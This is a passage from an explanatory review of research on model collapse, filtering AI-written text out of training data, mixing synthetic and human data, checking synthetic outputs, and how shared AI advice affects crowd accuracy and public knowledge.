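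Fresh real data reduces the effect of old errors even if developers discard earlier datasets. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses image generators that train in each round on a mixture of real samples and the current model's output. If a fraction *r* of the mixture is real, an error shrinks to (1 − *r*)²ᵐ of its original size after *m* rounds. After ten rounds, 12 percent of the error remains if a tenth of the data is real, and about a millionth remains if half is. But if each round adds new errors of similar size, the total never falls to zero.

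### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of these papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "collapse" to mean different things. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions, many of them unstated, across 28 papers.

| What changes over the rounds | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data | It rises catastrophically; it rises at all; it grows without limit |
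| Benefit of more data | Error stops falling with more data in the way it does for real data |
| Range of output | Variety shrinks to nothing; whole categories vanish or blur together; rare content vanishes; content appears that real data never contained |

In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

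Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar problem in the *Nature* study's theory, as presented in an earlier version. The theory defines collapse as the loss of rare content and then of resemblance to the original, but it also proves that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the true one grows without limit. The distance grows because the fitted curve's mean drifts away from the true mean, not because its variance shrinks. In the language experiment, perplexity rose, fell somewhat and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level, which would not count as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited growth.

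*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by what happens in a single run instead of by an average over many. This definition suits developers, who train only one line of models. The average can mislead them, as it does when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The variance shrinks and the mean takes ever smaller steps, so in almost every run the mean settles at a finite distance from the truth. The expected distance grows without limit only because of rare runs in which the variance became very large. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that individual runs collapse, for both regression and normal distributions, unless the datasets grow fast enough or the old data is kept.

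The other main objection in *Position* is about realism, since nobody deletes the web after training a model. Developers also filter their data and use more of it each time. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error is unlikely to grow without limit or rise catastrophically. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is partly a defence of that work, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

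Their argument from timescales is weaker. In a setting like that of the lost fact, the expected number of rounds before all documents are identical grows in proportion to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of the data's variety. For a dataset the size of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But rare content can disappear much sooner, because its chance of being missed depends on how many times it is expected to appear in the sample. An item with an expected count of one is missing 37 percent of the time, whether the sample contains a thousand documents or a trillion.

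Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare content is at risk and say that nobody knows how much of it will disappear, or how fast. They note that research on replacing and accumulating data has dealt almost entirely with average error. Leading models have kept improving while synthetic text has spread across the web. This is good evidence against a rapid decline in average performance, but much weaker evidence about obscure facts or minority languages, which contribute little to an average.

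### From one line of models to a crowd

Collapse, the loss of variety within a line of models, can occur without correlated error, in which different models make the same mistakes. If 1,000 lines each start from their own sample of 1,000 human documents and then train only on their own output, every line ends up repeating a single document. But the document mostly differs from line to line, so the group keeps much of the variety that each line lost. Conversely, several models can write in many styles about many subjects and still share a misconception.

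Models descended from a common ancestor have correlated errors because they all start with its mistakes and none can recover from its output what it has lost. In the regression example, suppose a line of models runs for *k* rounds with replacement and then splits into branches that run separately for *m* more. Each round adds *V* to the expected squared error, so each branch ends with (*k* + *m*)*V*, of which any two branches share *kV*. The correlation between their errors is *k*/(*k* + *m*). After five common rounds and five separate ones it is 0.5, and by the formula for the effective number of sources, even an unlimited number of branches is equivalent to only two independent models.

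Keeping the original data makes each model more accurate, but it can also make the models' errors more alike. Suppose many developers start with the same real dataset and each adds only their own models' output. Each model's error approaches 1.64*V*, where *V* is the error from the shared starting data. The correlation between models' errors approaches 0.61, so an unlimited number of such models is equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If the developers instead replaced their old data with their models' output, the errors would become less correlated over time, but only because each model would keep accumulating errors of its own.

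Developers can also train models on a shared pool of text from many models. One model can then supply content that another has lost, which slows collapse, but it can pass on its mistakes in the same way. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested how this affects performance, using groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the wikitext2 articles equally among the models in each group. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all of the group's generated text and divided it equally again.

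A single model trained on all the data did best at first, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity on real text across the ten rounds. The groups of 16 started badly because each model had seen only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved with time. Larger models deteriorated faster when there were only one or two of them, which increased the advantage of having more models. Adding 10 percent of real data in every round also helped, though less than increasing the number of models did.

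Hodel and West suggest that different models correct each other's errors. But with a fixed amount of data per group, each model in a group of 16 also trained for fewer steps per round and so moved away from its starting point more slowly, which could also explain the result. They measured the average performance of the individual models, which doesn't show whether the models' mistakes became more alike. Starting as copies of one model and repeatedly learning from the same shuffled pool would tend to make those mistakes more alike.

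Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *SIGMA* that most research follows one model learning from itself, or a student model learning from a fixed teacher, whereas synthetic text on the web comes from many models that also retrieve each other's pages. *LLM Web Dynamics*, which they cite, simulates a network of models connected through retrieval and studies how their output converges. *SIGMA* converts a model's replies into embeddings and estimates how much space these fill. The estimate falls when the replies become alike, but it does not detect a mistake that several varied models share.

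*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a theory of networks in which some models learn from others. It calls a source stable if its information does not drift from round to round, as with a fixed set of real data. A model that receives nothing from stable sources is unstable and varies more and more widely. The paper proves, for a wide range of settings, that a model collapses if and only if a chain of training data, of any length, leads to it from an unstable model. The share of synthetic data does not decide the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns only from another model's output but does not collapse, because that other model learns only from stable sources.

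A model can avoid collapse without being an independent source. If ten developers each train a model on the output of one stable teacher, all ten models may avoid collapse and still inherit the teacher's mistakes. On the questions where they do, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the teacher's own answer.

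## How training sets are built from a web that contains AI text

Developers unknowingly add synthetic text to training sets when they crawl the web, and they also make it on purpose, usually by having a model rewrite existing pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of one dataset, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens. Several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Phi-4's developers credit synthetic data with better reasoning but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's grounding in facts.

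None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The figures also cover only text the developers generated themselves, because they can only estimate how much AI writing the crawled pages contained.

### Older archives

The simplest defence is to keep text collected before chatbots existed. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from crawls made between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two as AI-written. Keeping such text in the training data also limits how far errors can build up when models train on model output. But the supply of old text doesn't grow, and a model trained only on it would have no information about later events.

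Even text that predates ChatGPT may have been written by a machine, especially in smaller languages. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected Kazakh passages that provably existed before ChatGPT. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of a random sample of 52 to be sound. Of the rest, twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly Russian. An old archive in such a language may therefore contain one translation program's mistakes on many pages.

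### Filtering out AI text

A filter scores each crawled page and keeps those on one side of a threshold. Many check only surface features, such as whether a page is in English. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines what happens to pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. A reconstruction of a standard filtering process kept 3 percent of the maze pages. One such page was in FineWeb, a public training dataset, where the language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. One page among more than 443 million documents will do no harm, but fluent AI articles would presumably pass surface filters much more easily than gibberish does.

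Detectors built to recognise AI writing remove more of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 33 percent of English-only pages contain AI text. Suppose a developer filters these pages with Open Pangram, which catches roughly 72.5 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human ones. Of every 100 pages, the filter removes about 24 of the 33 AI pages and 3 of the 67 human ones, so the AI share falls to 12 percent. Running the same detector again would remove nothing more.

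A second AI-text detector helps less than its accuracy suggests if it tends to miss the same texts as the first. On one benchmark, Open Pangram missed 28 percent of AI texts and Binoculars missed 27 percent. If their misses were independent, about 8 percent of the texts would escape both. Because the misses have a correlation of 0.27, about 13 percent escape both.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole batches of documents rather than single pages, which averages out errors on individual pages. They compare each batch's vocabulary and predictability with those of text from before generative AI. In their small tests, a simple way of setting the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, though a better method fixed this. In a trial training run, they found no loss of accuracy from the AI text itself, but they did find a risk of harm from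 removing more text than was actually synthetic, so an overly strict filter can do more damage than it prevents.

### What detectors do to rare languages and styles

Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages from before 2022 as AI-written, and 4.5 percent of English-only ones. In benchmarks for other languages, it caught only 36 percent of AI texts. Its false alarms cluster on particular sites, apparently because page templates trigger them, so a filter may remove most of one site instead of a few pages from many.

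The results for Kazakh are worse. Ozaman tested five public detectors trained on English. One of them flagged 81.4 percent of human passages but only 52.2 percent of machine-written ones. Filtering with it would turn a collection that is 25 percent AI-written into one that is 46 percent AI-written. When Ozaman reset the thresholds to flag about 1 percent of human text, none of the five caught more than 1.3 percent of AI text.

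Training on Kazakh examples helps a lot. Ozaman's own detector wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of human passages. It caught 85.2 percent of the text from AI models it had been trained to recognise, but only 61.3 percent from two models built for Kazakh. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Ozaman saw test results before choosing the detector's final settings.

Detectors can also wrongly flag some styles of English as AI text. Many treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use fewer different words and simpler sentences. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98 percent of English-test essays by Chinese students.

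The size of this bias is disputed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. The same paper says the evidence about autistic writers is so far anecdotal. Ozaman cites a Czech study that found no systematic bias against non-native writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that high scores may reflect a writer's subject or field instead of language skill, so it compares detector scores for the same document before and after professional editing.

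Where this bias exists, filtering removes rare content much as model collapse does. If one document in 1,000 is in a certain style and the filter removes 98 percent of those documents, only about one in 50,000 documents will be in that style.

### Removing near-duplicates

Copies of a page give its claims more weight in training without adding evidence. To find them, developers commonly break each page into short overlapping sequences of words. They then divide the number of sequences two pages share by the number that appear in either page, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Ozaman treated pages that scored 0.8 or more as duplicates. This works well on plain copies, reducing five mirrors of one article to a single document.

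Deduplication easily misses rewrites. When it compares five-word sequences, changing one word in every 40 alters five of every 40 sequences. The two versions then share 35 of every 45 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.78. This is below the threshold for removal, so both stay in the training set. An AI rewrite usually changes far more than one word in 40, so several rewrites of one report can remain. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also delete separate reports that share stock phrases.

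Deliberately generated text can be repetitive in ways that this test misses. Niklaus and colleagues had models turn web pages into mathematics problems. Of 10,000 outputs from a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began with "Problem:", while those from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, had 1,897 different openings. Models trained on SmolLM2's problems scored higher than those trained on Qwen's, even though in a smaller sample only 68 percent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen's. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety, but SmolLM2 had also practised rewriting tasks during its own training, which could explain some of its advantage.

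### Mixing human and synthetic text

After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With plenty of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than web pages. A one-third share of textbook-style text eventually beat plain web text, but a two-thirds share did worse. The web pages were unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up low-quality pages.

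Other experiments found quite different best shares.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | About 30%, rephrased text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 60–80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | About 25% |

Niklaus and colleagues' higher figure partly reflects how they tested their models. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions. They had rewritten web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers, and some of these formats resemble the benchmarks. Their models' average score rose from 13.8 with a curated web dataset to 16.8 with the best mixture, though they caution that some of this gain may come from matching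 the tests' format. Removing all the human text lowered the score from 14.3 to 12.3 when the rewritten text was tutorials, but hardly changed it when the rewritten text was mathematics problems. The losses were mainly in everyday common sense.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that larger models benefit from a larger synthetic share. Its 6-billion-parameter model received a synthetic share of at most 25 percent, so the best share could be higher still. Kang and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models tend to tolerate less synthetic text.

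The timing of synthetic text in training also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports small experiments in which a fixed share of synthetic text throughout training always gave worse results than real text alone. Pretraining on good synthetic text before using the real text gave better results.

Letting software adjust each data source's share of the training mix can make a model worse. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) reports that models trained on three fixed mixtures solved 18.9 to 20.1 percent of programming problems within 20 attempts, compared with 16.5 percent for a model trained without synthetic data. When an automatic scheduler could freely reweight the sources, it cut one set of coding examples to about 1 percent of the adjustable data, and the success rate fell to between 9.1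 and 16.5 percent.

Developers also can't be sure how much human text a mixture contains. FineWeb, the source of Niklaus and colleagues' "original" pages, now includes crawls up to June 2025, so some of its text is probably synthetic too.

### Why checking can improve a model

A good check can make synthetic data more accurate than the model that produced it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, which standard software can calculate exactly. The model's first answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4 percent of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2 percent, so the model's own ratings were a poor way to pick out the good answers.

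A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original model. Keeping only answers close to the true eigenvalues nearly doubled accuracy, because calculating those eigenvalues supplied information that the generating model lacked.

How much a check adds depends on two rates. Suppose the generator is wrong on a fraction *p* of items, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of right items and ψ of wrong ones. Right items then outnumber wrong ones in the training set if (1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ, which is the same as

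*p* < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple two-label classifier trained on unlimited data is perfectly accurate on one side of this threshold and fails completely on the other. The more common label wins, as in a very large majority vote.

The check multiplies the odds that an item is right by φ/ψ, the rate at which it keeps right items divided by the rate at which it keeps wrong ones, just as an independent source multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If the generator is wrong 60 percent of the time, the odds that an item is right start at 4 to 6. A checker that keeps 90 percent of right items and 30 percent of wrong ones raises those odds to 12 to 6, so two thirds of the kept items are right. If it kept both kinds at the same rate, the training set would shrink without becoming more accurate.

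### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker lets through errors that it shares with the generator. Suppose 60 percent of the generator's answers are right, 20 percent contain random mistakes, and 20 percent repeat an error that the checker also makes. The checker keeps 90 percent of the right answers, 10 percent of those with random mistakes, and all of those with the shared error.

| Kind of answer | Before the check | After the check |
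|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 71% |
| Slip | 20% | 3% |
| Shared misconception | 20% | 26% |

Average accuracy improves, but the shared misconception takes up more of the training set, which a developer who measured only the average would miss.

Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Feng and colleagues also had Llama 2 write news summaries, then kept those that a model found most predictable. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama 2 improved on the original model. Feng and colleagues think Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and the selected summaries also covered news articles it had not seen in training, so the result doesn't show that models are good judges of their own facts. Selection by comparison with human-written summaries worked best.

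*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines instruction tuning, which follows pretraining. Synthetic examples strengthened some skills that a Llama 3 model already had, such as solving problems about money, and weakened others, such as algebra. The researchers therefore generated questions aimed at the model's weak skills and kept those on which its answers moderately disagreed with one another. A stronger outside model then supplied checked answers.

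With this method, a small Qwen 3 model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 72.9 percent, compared with 71.9 percent after training on human data. A standard way of generating questions, with the same outside model checking the answers, reached 71.5 percent, so the choice of questions explains most of the gain over the standard method. The outside model still limits the training, because any mistake it misses goes into the data. Models from different developers that rely on the same checker may therefore learn the same mistakes.

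### Recycled labels

Developers also use models to help choose which data to keep. For example, the filter that selected FineWeb's high-quality pages relied on Llama 3's ratings of their educational value. This kind of selection can introduce errors before the main training begins.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study the problem in statistical prediction with many candidate variables. A selection step ranks the variables by how strongly they relate to the labels and keeps the top few. If each round's labels come from a model trained on the previous round's labels, the ranking gradually stops reflecting the original data. In their simplest case, with half as many training examples as variables, the average signal halves each round, falling to 3 percent of its original level after five rounds. Eventually the selection is no better than chance,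 so if two of 100 variables matter and the step keeps ten, it keeps both only about 1 percent of the time.

Zhang and Chen saw the same drift in a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. Refitting the final model with real labels did not undo the damage, because the model could no longer use the dropped variables. Keeping half the labels real reduced the loss, as did accumulating earlier data. Neither remedy is guaranteed to work, because an irrelevant variable correlated with relevant ones can outrank them no matter how much data there is. FineWeb's filter used a model's ratings only once, so the result suggests a risk from repeated use but does not show that today's filters have failed.

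### Fewer new answers in public

All of these defences work better with a steady supply of new human text, and chat assistants may be reducing it. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by about 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The quality of posts, as rated by other users, did not change significantly. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so ChatGPT had replaced more than beginners' questions.

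Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but mainly among newer users. They found none in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people also go there for company. Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how much today's far more capable assistants have changed what people post.

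The loss matters most for new problems. When a software update causes an error that isn't in any archive, a programmer has to test a fix. Posting the result on a public forum gives any AI developer an outside check to train on, but if the programmer works it out with an AI assistant, the result may stay in a private chat.

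## When many people consult the same models

People who use an AI assistant bring its answers to the polls, forecasts and committees they join. Each person may become more accurate while the group becomes less accurate, as happened to the three guessers who shared an adviser. Before chatbots existed, researchers ran similar experiments with people who could see each other's estimates, and the early results seemed to conflict.

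### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average estimate, all 12 estimates or neither.

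Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay closer to the edge of their range. Ideally, six of the 12 estimates would fall on each side of the true value, but social influence cut the number on the side with fewer estimates by about one. Participants nevertheless became more confident.

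"Undermine" is a strong word, because the group's error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to lopsided guesses. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, but their geometric mean, which is less affected by a few huge numbers, was 174. Showing people the average of 838 pulled low guesses up towards the truth. By the diversity prediction theorem, a smaller spread with no increase in group error also means that the average individual became more accurate.

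A larger experiment found that the group could improve too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes this experiment, which Becker published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. In it, 1,040 people were placed in networks of 40, and another 320 worked alone. Each person in a network made an estimate, saw the average estimate of their connections, and revised twice.

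In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent, average individual error by 23 percent, and the error of the group's mean by 10 percent. Groups of people who worked alone did not improve significantly. The networks improved because less accurate people revised their estimates more. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 100 and 140, their mean is 120. If the accurate person then moves a tenth of the way towards the other, to 104, and the inaccurate one moves halfway, to 120, the mean falls to 112. If both had moved equally far towards each other, the mean would have stayed at 120.

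In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show from the diversity prediction theorem that when diversity falls, individuals on average gain more accuracy than their group, or lose less. Diversity fell in 90 percent of 2,236 trials from six earlier experiments. The group's mean follows a separate rule:

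change in mean ÷ standard deviation of first estimates = *c* × *r*

Here *c* measures how unequal people's influence is, and *r* is the correlation between a person's influence and how far their first estimate lay above the truth. A group that guesses too high therefore becomes more accurate if people with lower estimates have more influence. This effect may have been too small to detect in the Zurich groups. Becker's simulations, based on the Zurich study's data, suggest that it had too few people to find an improvement like the one seen later.

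The effect of concentrated influence also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few guesses were enormous and to hurt when the guesses were more evenly spread. Enormous guesses distort a plain average, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one.

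### One adviser for everyone

An AI model that everyone consults is like the well-connected person in Becker's networks, except that it may draw on much more knowledge than a random participant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* adds that people consult it in private, so nobody sees how many others got the same advice.

Suppose the crowd's average error is *b*, the model's error is *a*, and everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the model's answer. The crowd's error becomes (1 − *w*)*b* + *wa*, and its diversity shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of what it was. Take a crowd that guesses 10 too low on average, with a diversity of 900, and a model that guesses 20 too low. If everyone moves halfway:

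| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's squared error | 100 | 225 |
| Diversity | 900 | 225 |
| Average individual squared error | 1,000 | 450 |

The model's squared error is 400, so listening to it makes the average person more accurate, but the crowd's error more than doubles. If the model had guessed 5 too high, the crowd would have ended up only 2.5 too low. A crowd with almost no shared bias, like the one in Plymouth, can lose the most accuracy from shared advice, because even a very good model is likely to be further from the truth than the crowd's average.

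### When ignoring one's own evidence is rational

People who can see what others chose, but not why, may stop using their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee described this kind of herding in 1992. The same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, gave it its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade begins when a person who has seen earlier choices does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

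Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, one of which is better, and can see the earlier choices. Each person has a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and follows it when the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced. If the first two people choose restaurant A, both must have had hints in its favour. The third person then rationally chooses A even with a hint for B, because two hints outweigh one. Since the third person would choose A with either hint, the fourth person learns nothing from the third choice and is in the same position. Everyone after that also chooses A, whatever their own hint.

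If the early choices differ, they cancel out, and the cascade starts once one restaurant is two hints ahead. The chance that the worse restaurant gets there first is

0.3² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 15.5 percent

A queue of a million people is therefore right 84.5 percent of the time, only slightly more often than a majority vote of five people who never saw each other's choices (83.7 percent). Cascades are also easy to break. A single public hint in favour of B, as strong as one private hint, would make the next person's own evidence matter again.

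A shared assistant can have the same effect even when people don't decide one after another. Suppose the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and each person's hunch is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the assistant and of other people. When the two conflict, the odds favour the assistant by 27 to 7, so a sensible person follows it. Everyone's accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent. But a vote among a million users is also right only 90 percent of the time, whereas a vote based on their hunches would almost never be wrong. If people wrote down their hunches before consulting the assistant, the group could still use that evidence.

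### Experiments with AI advice

Some of the best-known experiments measure variety instead of accuracy. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers of very short stories could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) examined at what stage of writing the variety disappears. People wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help, and the researchers used embeddings to compare each metaphor with the average of the others. Most of the loss occurred when AI supplied the ideas. Groups of people with different native languages still produced more varied metaphors when they used AI, as long as they came up with the ideas themselves. Neither experiment measured accuracy.

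Experiments that do measure accuracy often measure it for each person separately. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people make predictions about income, reoffending and dating before and after seeing advice from panels of AI models. Advice from three models improved individual accuracy in most cases, whether or not the models agreed. Advice from five models produced no significant improvement when the models were almost evenly split. Even when individual accuracy improves, a group vote could become less accurate if the advice leads people to make the same mistakes.

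Forecasting offers more direct evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when it was told to be overconfident. The researchers also tested whether the assistant made the crowd's combined forecast worse by reducing the variety of individual forecasts, but their data did not consistently support that. One study of one kind of assistant can't rule the problem out, but it shows that shared advice doesn't always noticeably harm a crowd's forecast.

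Groups can also use people and models as separate sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that groups mixing people and models outperformed groups of either kind alone in Abels and Lenaerts's *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), which compared groups of 2 to 16 members. The models were individually more accurate, while the people's answers were more varied. People who had already consulted those models might add much less to a group's accuracy.

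In an earlier study by Schoenegger's team, models given the median human forecast became 17 to 28 percent more accurate. Averaging the separate human and model forecasts was even more accurate.

An assistant can also bring out what people already know instead of supplying an answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) asked 414 participants to choose between candidates in groups, with information about the best candidate divided among each group's members. Groups shared more of this information when an AI facilitator addressed everyone together than when it helped members individually or was absent. In half of the groups it addressed together, two or three members had access to all of the best candidate's exceptional attributes. This is the opposite of a cascade, because private evidence enters the discussion before the group decides.

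### One algorithm for many firms

Shared advice can also do harm when nobody combines the answers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a group of firms can make worse decisions after they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods they used before. They called this shared use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture."

Suppose two firms each hire one of the same three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are interchangeable. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. A firm's own reviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks that applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

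| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5 percent chance instead of 44 percent. The chance is higher with separate reviewers because the second firm often spots the outstanding applicant after the first has missed them, while a shared algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

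Greater accuracy can make up for the lost second opinion. If the algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant first 80 percent of the time and second 10 percent, each firm's chance of hiring that applicant would be 45 percent, better than with separate reviewers. Greater accuracy also made up for the loss for employers in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues.

### What people stop learning

All these examples assume that people's own knowledge stays fixed. Over a longer period, AI advice may change how much people learn and how much they share. Two models of this process describe a "knowledge collapse", which is different from the collapse of AI models trained on their own output.

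In Andrew Peterson's 2024 model, people can learn from the full range of what is known or, more cheaply, from an AI whose answers leave out rare knowledge. What they learn forms the public's beliefs. In the main version, making the AI 20 percent cheaper leaves those beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would be without the discount. The result depends on the AI leaving out rare knowledge and on people being slow to notice what they are missing.

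In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) focus on the effort people put into learning. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people learn about their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they ignore that benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. The AI gives advice only about the individual case.

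Accurate advice therefore improves today's decisions and reduces effort. Less effort adds less to general knowledge, and with less general knowledge, learning about one's own case is worth less, so the next generation makes even less effort. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of people's estimate), its value in the next period, *X*′, follows

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *D*

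where *E* is total effort, *k* is how much each unit of effort adds, and *D* is how much the world changes between periods. Without new effort, old knowledge becomes outdated.

Whether knowledge can vanish completely depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. The cost of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, and a smaller α means a stronger response. When *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is 1.2, that power is 2.5. When *X* falls to a hundredth of its size, the effort needed falls to one ten-thousandth, but the effort people make falls to one hundred-thousandth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If α is 1.5, the power is 1, and the same fall in *X* reduces people's effort only to a hundredth, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers.

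When α is below 1.25, the outcome depends on the initial level of general knowledge, and sufficiently accurate AI causes a collapse from any starting level. Better AI can still reduce general knowledge when α is above 1.25, but can't drive it to zero.

Nobody knows which side of this line real people fall on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model, including that people's response has not been measured and that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where AI generates its own data. If this data is an imperfect substitute for human effort, a collapse can still happen, but some general knowledge survives. The amount that survives then matters more than whether the outcome counts as a collapse, and AI systems that make discoveries would increase that amount.

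In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and doesn't overlap with the next, so nobody can pass on knowledge in person. A few people who teach or enjoy learning for its own sake could also keep general knowledge from disappearing.

The evidence that people contribute less is stronger than the evidence that knowledge is collapsing. Besides the decline on Stack Overflow, Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Fewer public contributions do not by themselves show that people know less.

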